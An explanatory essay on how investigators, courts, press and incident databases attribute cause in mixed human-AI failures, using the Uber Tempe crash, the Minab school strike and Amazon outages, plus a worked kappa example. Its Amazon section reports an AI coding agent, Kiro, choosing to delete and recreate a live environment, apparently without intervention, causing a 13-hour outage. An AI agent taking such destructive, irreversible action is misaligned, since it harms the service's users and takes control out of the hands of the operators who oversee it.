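# How reliably reports assign cause when a person and an AI system both failed

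## What a finding of cause is, and how its reliability is measured

When an automated system and the person supervising it both fail and someone is harmed, an investigator, court, company, reporter or database editor has to write down what caused the harm. This statement is a causal attribution, and the people who build, regulate and oversee automated systems use it to decide what to change. A mixed failure is a harm to which both a person's conduct and a system's behaviour contributed. Attributing cause in a mixed failure is hard because there is always more than one true statement of what caused it.

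The death of Elaine Herzberg is unusually well documented. On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took twenty months to reach a finding. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the fullest account of the collision. Investigators examined both the car's sensor log and video of the operator.

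| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; label "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Label "other", standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label "bicycle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label "other", partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around | Looking down |
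| 1.2 | Label "bicycle", in the car's path; emergency; braking held back for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |

The changing labels mattered because the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed, so it had no record of someone walking steadily across the road. Uber's designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to step in. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could merely reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't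 prioritize between two sets of commands.

Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to interact with the system. The tablet's log contained no record of such activity, and a television show had been streaming on her phone account for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the phone.

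Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported that the Board's three members voted unanimously on the cause. They attributed the crash to the "failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and to monitor the automated system, because her phone had distracted her. They listed as contributing factors Uber's poor procedures for assessing risk, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that occurs when people watch a machine that seldom fails. They traced all of these to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

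That finding includes the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian only by implication, under "risk assessment". The failure appears in the longer list of conclusions, which fewer people will read.

### Two but-for causes

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. The test is to imagine removing only that factor and ask whether Herzberg would have lived.

The NTSB concluded that the operator, had she not been distracted, would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the crash site, as Herzberg was entering the neighbouring lane under working street lights. Using braking tests on the same road, the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time. Overall, it estimated that an attentive operator would have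 had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond.

The same test can be applied to the machine, leaving the operator's behaviour unchanged. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That evidence is weakened by the six months Uber had spent revising its system with this crash in view. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking against 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a commercial interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found much the same on a closed course, where a standard Volvo either stopped short of a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. The Volvo and Thatcham tests are evidence about Uber's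 decision to switch off Volvo's braking but not about the labelling error, so "the AI failed" covers several claims, each with its own evidence.

So both the person's failure and the system's were probably but-for causes. When either of two safeguards would have been enough to prevent harm, the harm requires both to fail, so each failure passes the but-for test. A company is trying to create this arrangement whenever it puts a capable person in charge of watching a machine.

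Herzberg's decision to cross also passes the but-for test. Uber's decision, about five months earlier, to cut the crew from two people to one may pass it too. So may a decorative brick path on the median that looked like a walkway, which the city later replaced with rocks, though investigators never established how Herzberg had reached the median. A list that long is hard to act on, so investigators sort it. A contributing factor is a condition that they say helped cause the event but list separately from the main cause. It need not pass the but-for test. For example, the Board never showed that stricter permits in Arizona would have kept this car off this road. The probable cause is the short official finding that ends an NTSB investigation, and people adopt it as well as discover it. Jennifer Homendy, who later chaired the Board, said in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair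 Collision* (2026) that members and staff meet in public to discuss a draft report and consider a proposed probable cause.

### Choosing "the" cause

The federal regulation, which PocketLaw reproduces, provides for "one or more probable causes", so the Board could have named both the operator and the company. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, seemed close to doing so when he opened the meeting. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", namely the company's safety culture. The Board, including Sumwalt, then voted for a probable cause that singled out the operator.

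The choice can be defended by ranking causes by who departed from what others could properly expect. Vasquez broke an explicit rule against using a phone, whereas the software was experimental, everyone involved expected it to make mistakes, and she was the safeguard against them. But Uber also does badly by that standard. The NTSB itself described people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. The human-factors consultant Marc Green, writing on Visual Expert, found it "highly surprising" that the Board accepted all this and still named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. I do not think the crash data can settle that dispute, because both sides accept the same data.

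A researcher who counted causes from news headlines would get three different answers from this one investigation. Two weeks before the vote, Streetsblog USA (2019) drew on investigation documents and ran a headline blaming software flaws. After the vote, AZPM, Arizona's public broadcaster, led with the distracted driver, while METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) put the company first.

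The choice matters less to a reader who finishes the report. The Board issued six recommendations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber. All six follow from the contributing factors and the safety culture behind them, so anyone who records only the probable cause leaves out the findings that led to the recommendations.

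### Cause, blame, responsibility and liability

A statement of cause concerns what made a difference to the outcome. Responsibility concerns duties, such as Vasquez's duty to watch the road and Uber's duty to watch its operators. People can neglect a duty without causing harm, as Uber's supervisors did on every uneventful shift whose video they never checked. Blame is a judgment that someone deserves reproach, and it depends on what that person knew and could have done. Statutes and courts attach legal liability to conduct under their own rules.

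The NTSB limits its findings to cause. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *§ 49.831.4 Nature of investigation*, its investigations are not meant to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". A separate statute keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Readers who see "failure of the vehicle operator" may well take it as blame anyway.

Prosecutors and the courts handled the case separately from the Board. In March 2019, eight months before the Board voted, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Negligent homicide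 requires that the defendant caused a death, while endangerment requires only that she recklessly exposed someone to a serious risk. Vasquez was therefore convicted without a trial on whether she caused Herzberg's death.

### Reliability and validity

To learn from many incidents at once, researchers have coders, who may be people or models, read each report and assign it to a category such as "human" or "AI". Reliability is whether coders working separately give the same report the same label, which is a separate question from validity, or whether the label is true.

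Coders can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If ten coders read the probable-cause sentence from the Tempe crash report and are asked whether the cause was human or AI, all ten will probably write "human". If the purpose was to find crashes in which software contributed to a death, they have all missed one. Adding more coders does not help, because they make the same error for the same reasons: they share a source, a training manual and a list of categories with no entry for "both". Disagreement does reveal error, because if two coders give one report different labels and only one can be right, at least one of them has made a mistake.

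A fixed list of categories can raise agreement between coders while narrowing what they can report. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, compared eight methods of accident analysis using the Tempe crash. Only two guide an analyst through every level, from equipment up to government policy. The study rated one of these, AcciMap, best overall. AcciMap is a chart that arranges causes by level, but the study noted that it has no built-in list of causes, which raises doubts about whether different analysts would produce the same chart. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) has such a list, but in that comparison it did not cover every level.

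### Kappa, worked through

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of reports on which two coders agree. It flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the agreement observed and pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose two coders label the same 100 reports.

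| | Coder B: human | Coder B: AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: human** | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| **Coder A: AI** | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 20 = 70 reports, so pₒ = 0.70. Each coder writes "human" 65 percent of the time. If they did so at random, both would write "human" on 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225 of the reports and both would write "AI" on 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.545. Then:

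κ = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.155 / 0.455 ≈ 0.34

The coders agreed 70 percent of the time, which is only about a third of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

Researchers usually translate kappa into words with a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977: up to 0.20 is "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". On that scale 0.34 is "fair", but on another common scale, from the statistician Joseph Fleiss, anything under 0.40 is "poor". Neither scale is based on evidence about how much disagreement does damage in practice, and Landis and Koch admitted that their cut-offs were arbitrary. With 100 reports, the margin of error here is roughly 0.2 either way, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from "slight" to "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

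Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. With 70 percent agreement and disagreements split 15–15, kappa is 0.40 if the coders agree on "human" 35 times and on "AI" 35 times. If they agree on "human" 65 times and on "AI" only 5 times, chance agreement rises to 0.68 and kappa falls to about 0.06. A low kappa from a collection in which nearly every report blames a person may therefore be due as much to the mix of cases as to the coders' disagreements.

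When categories have an order, such as "mainly human", "both" and "mainly AI", weighted kappa gives partial credit when raters choose neighbouring categories. The analyst chooses how much credit to give, so two weighted kappas are comparable only if they use the same weights.

### Knowing how it ended

None of these statistics can detect an error that every coder shares, and one likely source of shared error is that everyone who reads an accident report knows there was an accident. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable than it was because one knows that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly because its result was worse. Psychologists have tested the effects of outcome knowledge in experiments, and the Tempe video shows why it could matter. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez looked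 down for 26.5 seconds without a break, but nobody was crossing. That was much longer than the glance of about five seconds that made her the probable cause of a death.

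## The Minab school strike: how accounts of the cause changed

The Pentagon has held an inquiry into the US missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, but has not published it. Anyone who disputes an account of the cause has no published timeline to argue from, whereas the NTSB released one for the Tempe crash. Nearly everything the public knows about the cause comes from officials who would not give their names, and the emphasis of their accounts has shifted over nine months.

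The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. The school was on the same block as a Revolutionary Guards naval base, in a building that had once belonged to the base. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a death toll of 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian officials have said that at least 175 people died.

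### The first suspects

American forces entered the war using the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and can suggest targets. Within it, Anthropic's language model Claude scans and summarises documents. O'Connor reported that Maven helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also just been arguing in public over what the military could use Claude for, so it was natural to suspect AI.

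On March 8 a columnist objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) that the debate about AI obscured the people responsible. By mid-March more than 120 Democratic members of Congress had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how much the strikes had relied on AI. People suspected AI because the military was using it somewhere in the campaign. That was a good reason to ask whether AI had contributed to this strike, but it was not evidence about this target.

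On March 7 President Trump told reporters that the strike "was done by Iran", although Reuters had reported two days earlier that US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Trump could have seen more of the intelligence than any reporter, but he had a lot to lose if American forces were responsible, and he offered no evidence. On March 9 he said that he didn't know enough about it and would accept the inquiry's results.

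### March 11: old data

The New York Times (2026) first reported that old targeting data might explain the strike, when it described the inquiry's preliminary findings. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, had supplied data that still carried a military code for the school building. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, had used that data to set the missile's coordinates. But a fence had separated the building from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

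Investigators had found the outdated data but did not yet know why nobody had caught it. Intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and CENTCOM is supposed to check the data it receives. The inquiry had not yet determined how the old data reached CENTCOM or whether the DIA had anything newer.

Other outlets reported similar news that day. Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, cited two anonymous sources on the old data. On American responsibility, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two officials and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cited one. All of these people were describing the same unfinished inquiry, and some of them may have been the same people, so their agreement is weaker corroboration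 than the number of reports suggests. The Times did have independent evidence about who fired, including a verified video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the neighbouring base and the absence of Tomahawks from the arsenals of the other countries in the war. It had no comparable evidence about why the missile hit a school.

The sources also had different interests on the two questions. When they said the US was responsible, they contradicted the president, and officials who had reviewed the findings were uneasy about that. People seldom take that risk to make a false admission. The sources had less to fear when they discussed AI. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, and officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They blamed a kind of human error that is common in wartime. That answer was convenient for Hegseth's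 department, because he had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January. The Times did not reveal which agencies its sources worked for, and CENTCOM, the DIA and the geospatial agency each had a reason to hope that one of the others was at fault.

Outdated data and an unchecked assumption could have caused the Minab strike without AI, even if that explanation is convenient. The Times recalled that in 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and gave the military wrong targeting data, and the resulting airstrike killed three people in the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Those errors were enough to cause that strike without AI, but the precedent doesn't show whether Maven also played a part at Minab.

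### "Humans, not AI"

A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) went beyond "unlikely" to a definite conclusion. Albergotti relied on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. He wrote that officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and that analysts had missed public information about the school "or failed to add it to the database used for targeting". He thought AI would probably not have made that mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

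Much of this was inference from normal practice. The compound "would have been" a deliberate target, meaning one the military selects in advance, and it had "likely" been on a list CENTCOM had built over decades. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would have asked for computer vision software to compare old images with new ones. Former officials are well placed to know how CENTCOM usually handles a target, but not, from experience alone, whether it did so on February 28. Albergotti's experts did not know whether anyone had requested the comparison.

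The only person he quoted by name was Jack Shanahan, who had a stake in the reputation of military AI because he had been the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme. But in the interview Shanahan called for a better balance between people and machines and warned of the risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs".

The headline's contrast between humans and AI also conflates several different claims. Albergotti gives good reason to doubt that Claude picked the school, since the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets and this was a fixed site on an old list. But he offers no evidence against the claim that Maven sped up the work until people stopped checking it properly, and he raises that worry himself when he asks whether reviewers can keep up with the number of targets that AI compiles. If computer vision would have caught the mistake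 but nobody switched it on, people failed by using too little AI, which is almost the opposite complaint.

### Blaming the process

The Guardian also published an article that disputed the early suspicion, under a headline beginning "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing". On April 23 the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that it was a mistake to blame the technology, whether or not it had played a part. She blamed the way the Defense Department selects targets. She thought that poor data fed into a target-selection system had probably led to the strike, and that AI makes such errors happen faster and more often. But she argued that the department already knew how to prevent them. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it later hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Hegseth it scrapped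 the policies and eliminated the posts.

Crootof relied on public reports and misdated the strike to March. She has also long argued for schemes to compensate civilians for wartime accidents, and an institutional explanation suits that proposal. None of this counts against her reasoning, and her recommendation to rebuild the process applies whatever role AI turns out to have played. But for the same reason, it offers little help in deciding what to rebuild first. Slowing Maven down and cleaning up the DIA's records would both improve the process, and choosing between them requires knowing what AI did. She also did not show that the people who had lost their posts would have reviewed this target.

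Crootof and O'Connor both compare the strike with 1988, when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, but they give different causes for those deaths, even after several investigations. O'Connor wrote that there was no AI to speak of at the time and that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Crootof wrote that a primary cause was automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions. In her account, the ship's combat system displayed the airliner as a fighter, and the crew fired despite contradictory data.

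### The analyst's note from 2019

By the summer, new reporting had weakened the account that analysts had simply overlooked the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, reported that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database.

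Albergotti's aside about information that never got into the database was therefore closer to the truth than his main claim. The note also shifts attention to the military's main target database, which is not an AI system. The military built it in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main database.

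The unconnected tool may well have been a but-for cause. Military experts had told Albergotti that CENTCOM would have taken the site off its list if anyone had identified it as a school. If the analyst's note had reached the database, someone would probably have followed it up. This is uncertain because the reports describe only a note about changes at the site. The headline describes a note "saying one was a school", which the article's text does not support.

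Even this fairly specific fact can be read in two ways. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senator Tim Kaine told Hegseth that he expected the Pentagon's report to explain why the analyst's concerns "were ignored", which implies that someone saw them. If commanders never saw the note, the failure lay in the design of the databases and with whoever left them unconnected. If someone did see it and approved the target anyway, that person failed, and linking the databases would not have helped.

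CENTCOM could also have caught the mistake without the note. Military doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM vetted the target. Shanahan, again on the record, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The DIA, which runs the old database and is responsible for the late replacement, did not directly address the flaws and pointed to its analysts' thorough work.

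### The September account and the unpublished inquiry

Around September 20, Bloomberg published a fuller description of the Pentagon's inquiry, based on accounts from officials familiar with it. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarised the listed failures as outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed targeting timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

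In March officials thought AI was an unlikely cause, and in September heavy reliance on it was on the list. Both accounts can be true. The March officials were asking whether a program had produced the mistaken target, while heavy reliance means that people trusted software and presumably checked less as a result. The list does not include a malfunction of Maven or Claude. In November former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. It is unclear whether Minab was a mixed failure, because that depends on whether a system contributes to a harm when it works as designed and people are tempted to hurry as a result.

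The evidence so far is also too thin to show that reliance on AI was a but-for cause. Reviewers had left the wrong entry in the database several times since 2019, and most of that period was well before the rush of the war's first day, so a slower campaign might have repeated their mistake. But someone with an extra hour and a recent satellite image might have noticed the playground. Bloomberg's sources were in a position to know what the investigators had concluded, but they had a reason to present the inquiry as thorough. Readers cannot tell from a list whether the investigators ranked its items, or how they established that anyone had relied on AI too heavily.

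Some headlines went further than the list did. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian daily, gave its article an English title that attributed the strike to "Outdated Intel & AI Errors", but relying too much on a tool is different from the tool making an error. Erfan (2026), a partisan newsletter article, was titled *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, although the Pentagon had not publicly blamed anything. The article itself listed outdated images and staffing cuts as well as AI.

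The investigation's findings were still unreleased on November 26, O'Connor wrote. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an official said that CENTCOM had received the investigators' findings in April and needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. On May 19 CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June senators moved to withhold much of Hegseth's travel money until he handed over the report, WOKV reported. In July *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a further demand from Congress. In October the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported, in *美國五角大樓擬將伊朗學校致命空襲調查報告推遲至中期選舉後* (2026), that the Pentagon planned to hold the report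 until after the midterm elections, which took place on November 3.

CNN also reported that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Failures that go back years do take time to trace, but the delay is hard to reconcile with a wish to examine them more deeply. CENTCOM, which approved the target, received the findings about its own conduct and helped decide what further work they needed. The NTSB had no part in the Tempe crash it investigated, and it voted on its finding in public.

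### Two database entries

Meanwhile, two public databases of AI incidents had recorded the strike. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles and classifies them automatically. As of March 19, its entry was titled *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which collects reports of AI harms and near harms, lists the strike as *Incident 1492*. Researchers can count entries from either database without reading the underlying articles.

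| | OECD monitor | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the event | An AI system, "reportedly Claude", "caused a fatal targeting error" | The school "may have been mistaken for a military site"; the campaign used Maven, reportedly with Claude |
| Label | "AI hazard" | Main entity: "AI" |
| Author of the label | Program | Program |
| Articles attached | Six, in Italian, from March 18 and 19 | Two, from the Washington Post and the Guardian |

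The OECD entry contradicts itself. Its summary, which a program wrote, records 165 to 180 deaths, and the entry lists the type of harm as "Physical (death)". But the entry is labeled a "hazard", the monitor's term for a case in which AI could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. In the rationale for that label, the program wrote that "no direct harm or incident has occurred".

The program had apparently grouped the six attached articles, all about Claude and the military, as if they concerned one event. It classed three as hazards, two as background information and one as an incident. The one classed as an incident was an essay about red lines for AI, which, by the program's account, described Claude as having been used in targeting that led to a fatal error. The summary probably came from that essay. The rationale matches, word for word, the program's rationale for an article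 about Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon, which is not about the school, so the label probably came from that article.

A researcher who searched this monitor for incidents in which AI had killed people would therefore have missed Minab. Anyone who opened the entry would have read that AI caused the strike, even though officials had told the New York Times eight days earlier that this was unlikely. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, but this does not help a researcher who has downloaded only the labels.

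The description in the AI Incident Database entry has a named human editor and is carefully hedged with words such as "reportedly" and "purportedly". The label "AI" comes from a separate, machine-made classification under the MIT taxonomy. The relevant category records which entity "is presented as the main cause of the risk", so it concerns what the reports claim rather than what happened. The label is hard to defend even as a summary of those claims. The Washington Post article opens with people familiar with the matter saying that the school was on a US target list and may have been mistaken for a military site. The other article, from the Guardian, has a headline that treats blaming AI as a mistake.

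The same program also put the strike under "lack of capability or robustness", a category for AI systems that fail at their task. In March and April, no official had said that Maven or Claude failed in that way, and the September list does not describe such a failure either. The two articles attached to the label did not justify it, although it will prove correct if the Pentagon's report shows that Maven malfunctioned.

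### More AI as the remedy

The military acted on some explanation of the cause while the inquiry remained unpublished. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, summarising Bloomberg on September 22, reported that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM also brought in more information from public sources and tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

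The changes to Maven best fit Albergotti's account, which is that people missed signs a machine could have found, so a machine should look for them. They fit the September list less well. If people relied on AI too heavily, another AI check may encourage them to rely on it more, since a target that Maven has not flagged will look as though somebody has vetted it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* starts from the opposite concern to Albergotti's and calls for analysts who know when to question a machine's recommendations. The tighter review procedures are closer to that view, so CENTCOM may have been hedging between the two. The changes to Maven also expand a product that Palantir sells.

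The new checks would probably have flagged the Minab school, because it had its own website and its painted walls and sports field were visible from above. But an analyst had already flagged it in 2019, and it stayed on the target list. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so a flag protects a school only if someone must resolve it before the strike can go ahead. If Maven flagged one target in twenty, a day with 1,000 targets would require 50 decisions from people who are already short of time. Uber's engineers delayed their car's emergency braking because they feared false alarms, and officers who face too many flags will have the same reason to discount them.

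To learn whether the changes work, CENTCOM would have to count its mistaken strikes before and after them. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides. In August one official told The Intercept (2026) that CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and another said the remaining person had not yet finished the cases from Yemen.

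## Amazon's outages: a company explains failures involving its own AI tools

The Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab, but Amazon responded quickly when the Financial Times linked the company's outages to AI. It published two rebuttals in three weeks, one about its cloud business and one about its shopping site. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it had a commercial interest in how the outages were explained, and neither rebuttal came with logs or an incident review that outsiders could check.

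### Kiro and the deleted environment

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power to other businesses. In mid-December 2025 its Cost Explorer service, which shows customers what they are spending, went down in mainland China. Two months later the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon AI coding agent that can carry out actions as well as suggest them, make changes to the system. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the computing resources and settings that a service runs on), and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee as saying that engineers had "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention".

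Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Someone had misconfigured a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions. Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quoted the company as calling the AI tools' involvement a "coincidence" and saying the staff member had "broader permissions than expected".

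Amazon employees told the newspaper about another outage, which Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* linked to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI assistants. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. The company was disputing which division had the outage, though anyone who read only the denial might think there had been none. Amazon left open whether an AI tool had helped cause the outage.

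### The deleted reference to AI

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app had four serious failures in one week. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* repeated figures that other outlets had taken from internal documents. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On March 5, it lost another 6.3 million during an outage of about six hours, when shoppers could not check out or see prices. Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026) reported that Amazon at the time blamed "a software code deployment".

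The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for a meeting on March 10. In the note, Amazon staff described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each error did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting and that the Financial Times had seen both versions. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Nolan (2026) credited CNBC with reporting the deletion.

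Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools "in any way" and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial assertions, but did not say which.

The note and the rebuttal could both be accurate because they cover different periods and different kinds of change. The note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon was counting outages from a single week. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, as when an engineer follows an AI tool's advice but types the code by hand.

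The deletion is harder to interpret. Someone may have removed an embarrassing fact, or may have corrected a draft that blamed AI before anyone had checked. The engineers' reviews of the individual incidents could show which, but Amazon has not published them.

Amazon also did not say which outage involved the AI tool. OpenClawAI, an anonymous blog that draws on Business Insider's reporting, tied Amazon Q to the March 2 outage and blamed the larger one on a deployment that bypassed the company's safety checks. The blog is a weak source, but if it is right, the outage involving AI accounted for less than 2 percent of the orders reported lost on those two days. The Deep View, a newsletter, said Amazon had lost millions of orders to outages "connected to AI-generated code."

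### Could it have happened with any tool?

Amazon's main defence of Kiro was that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is correct as a claim about the permission, because an AWS role that allows deletion allows it whether a person, a script or an agent sends the command. That is a good reason to fix roles first.

The fact that a person could have caused the same outage does not show that a person would have. Whether Kiro made a difference depends on what the engineers would have done if they had done the same job by hand with the same faulty role. If they would have repaired the environment and left it running, Kiro's choice was a but-for cause of the outage, even if a person could easily have typed the same command. Similarly, a driver looking at a phone could have killed Elaine Herzberg in an ordinary car, but that doesn't prove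 Uber's software played no part in her death.

The same argument would also rule out the permission as a cause, because the role deleted nothing by itself and may have been too broad long before anyone used it to delete something.

Amazon could still be right to call Kiro's involvement a "coincidence". The consultant Corey Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, described Kiro's action as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds computing systems from a written template. Engineers often replace a faulty system this way because it can be quicker and cleaner than repairing it. If AWS engineers would have done the same here, the outage would have happened without Kiro.

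Amazon's account also doesn't explain how the role led to the deletion. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", which is a separate control from the role. Unless that control malfunctioned, someone either approved the deletion or had set Kiro to act without asking, and Amazon did not say which. If an engineer read the plan and approved it, a person made the final mistake. But if Kiro could delete without approval, Amazon's description of the outage as "not an AI autonomy issue" is hard to defend, because a broad permission is much more dangerous when an agent can use it without asking.

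Amazon could offer the same defence for the March incident, because an outdated wiki page can mislead anyone who reads it. But someone who opens the page may notice that it is old or that it concerns a different system, and an AI tool's answer can leave out both facts. Amazon's word "inferred" also suggests that the page may not have contained the bad advice.

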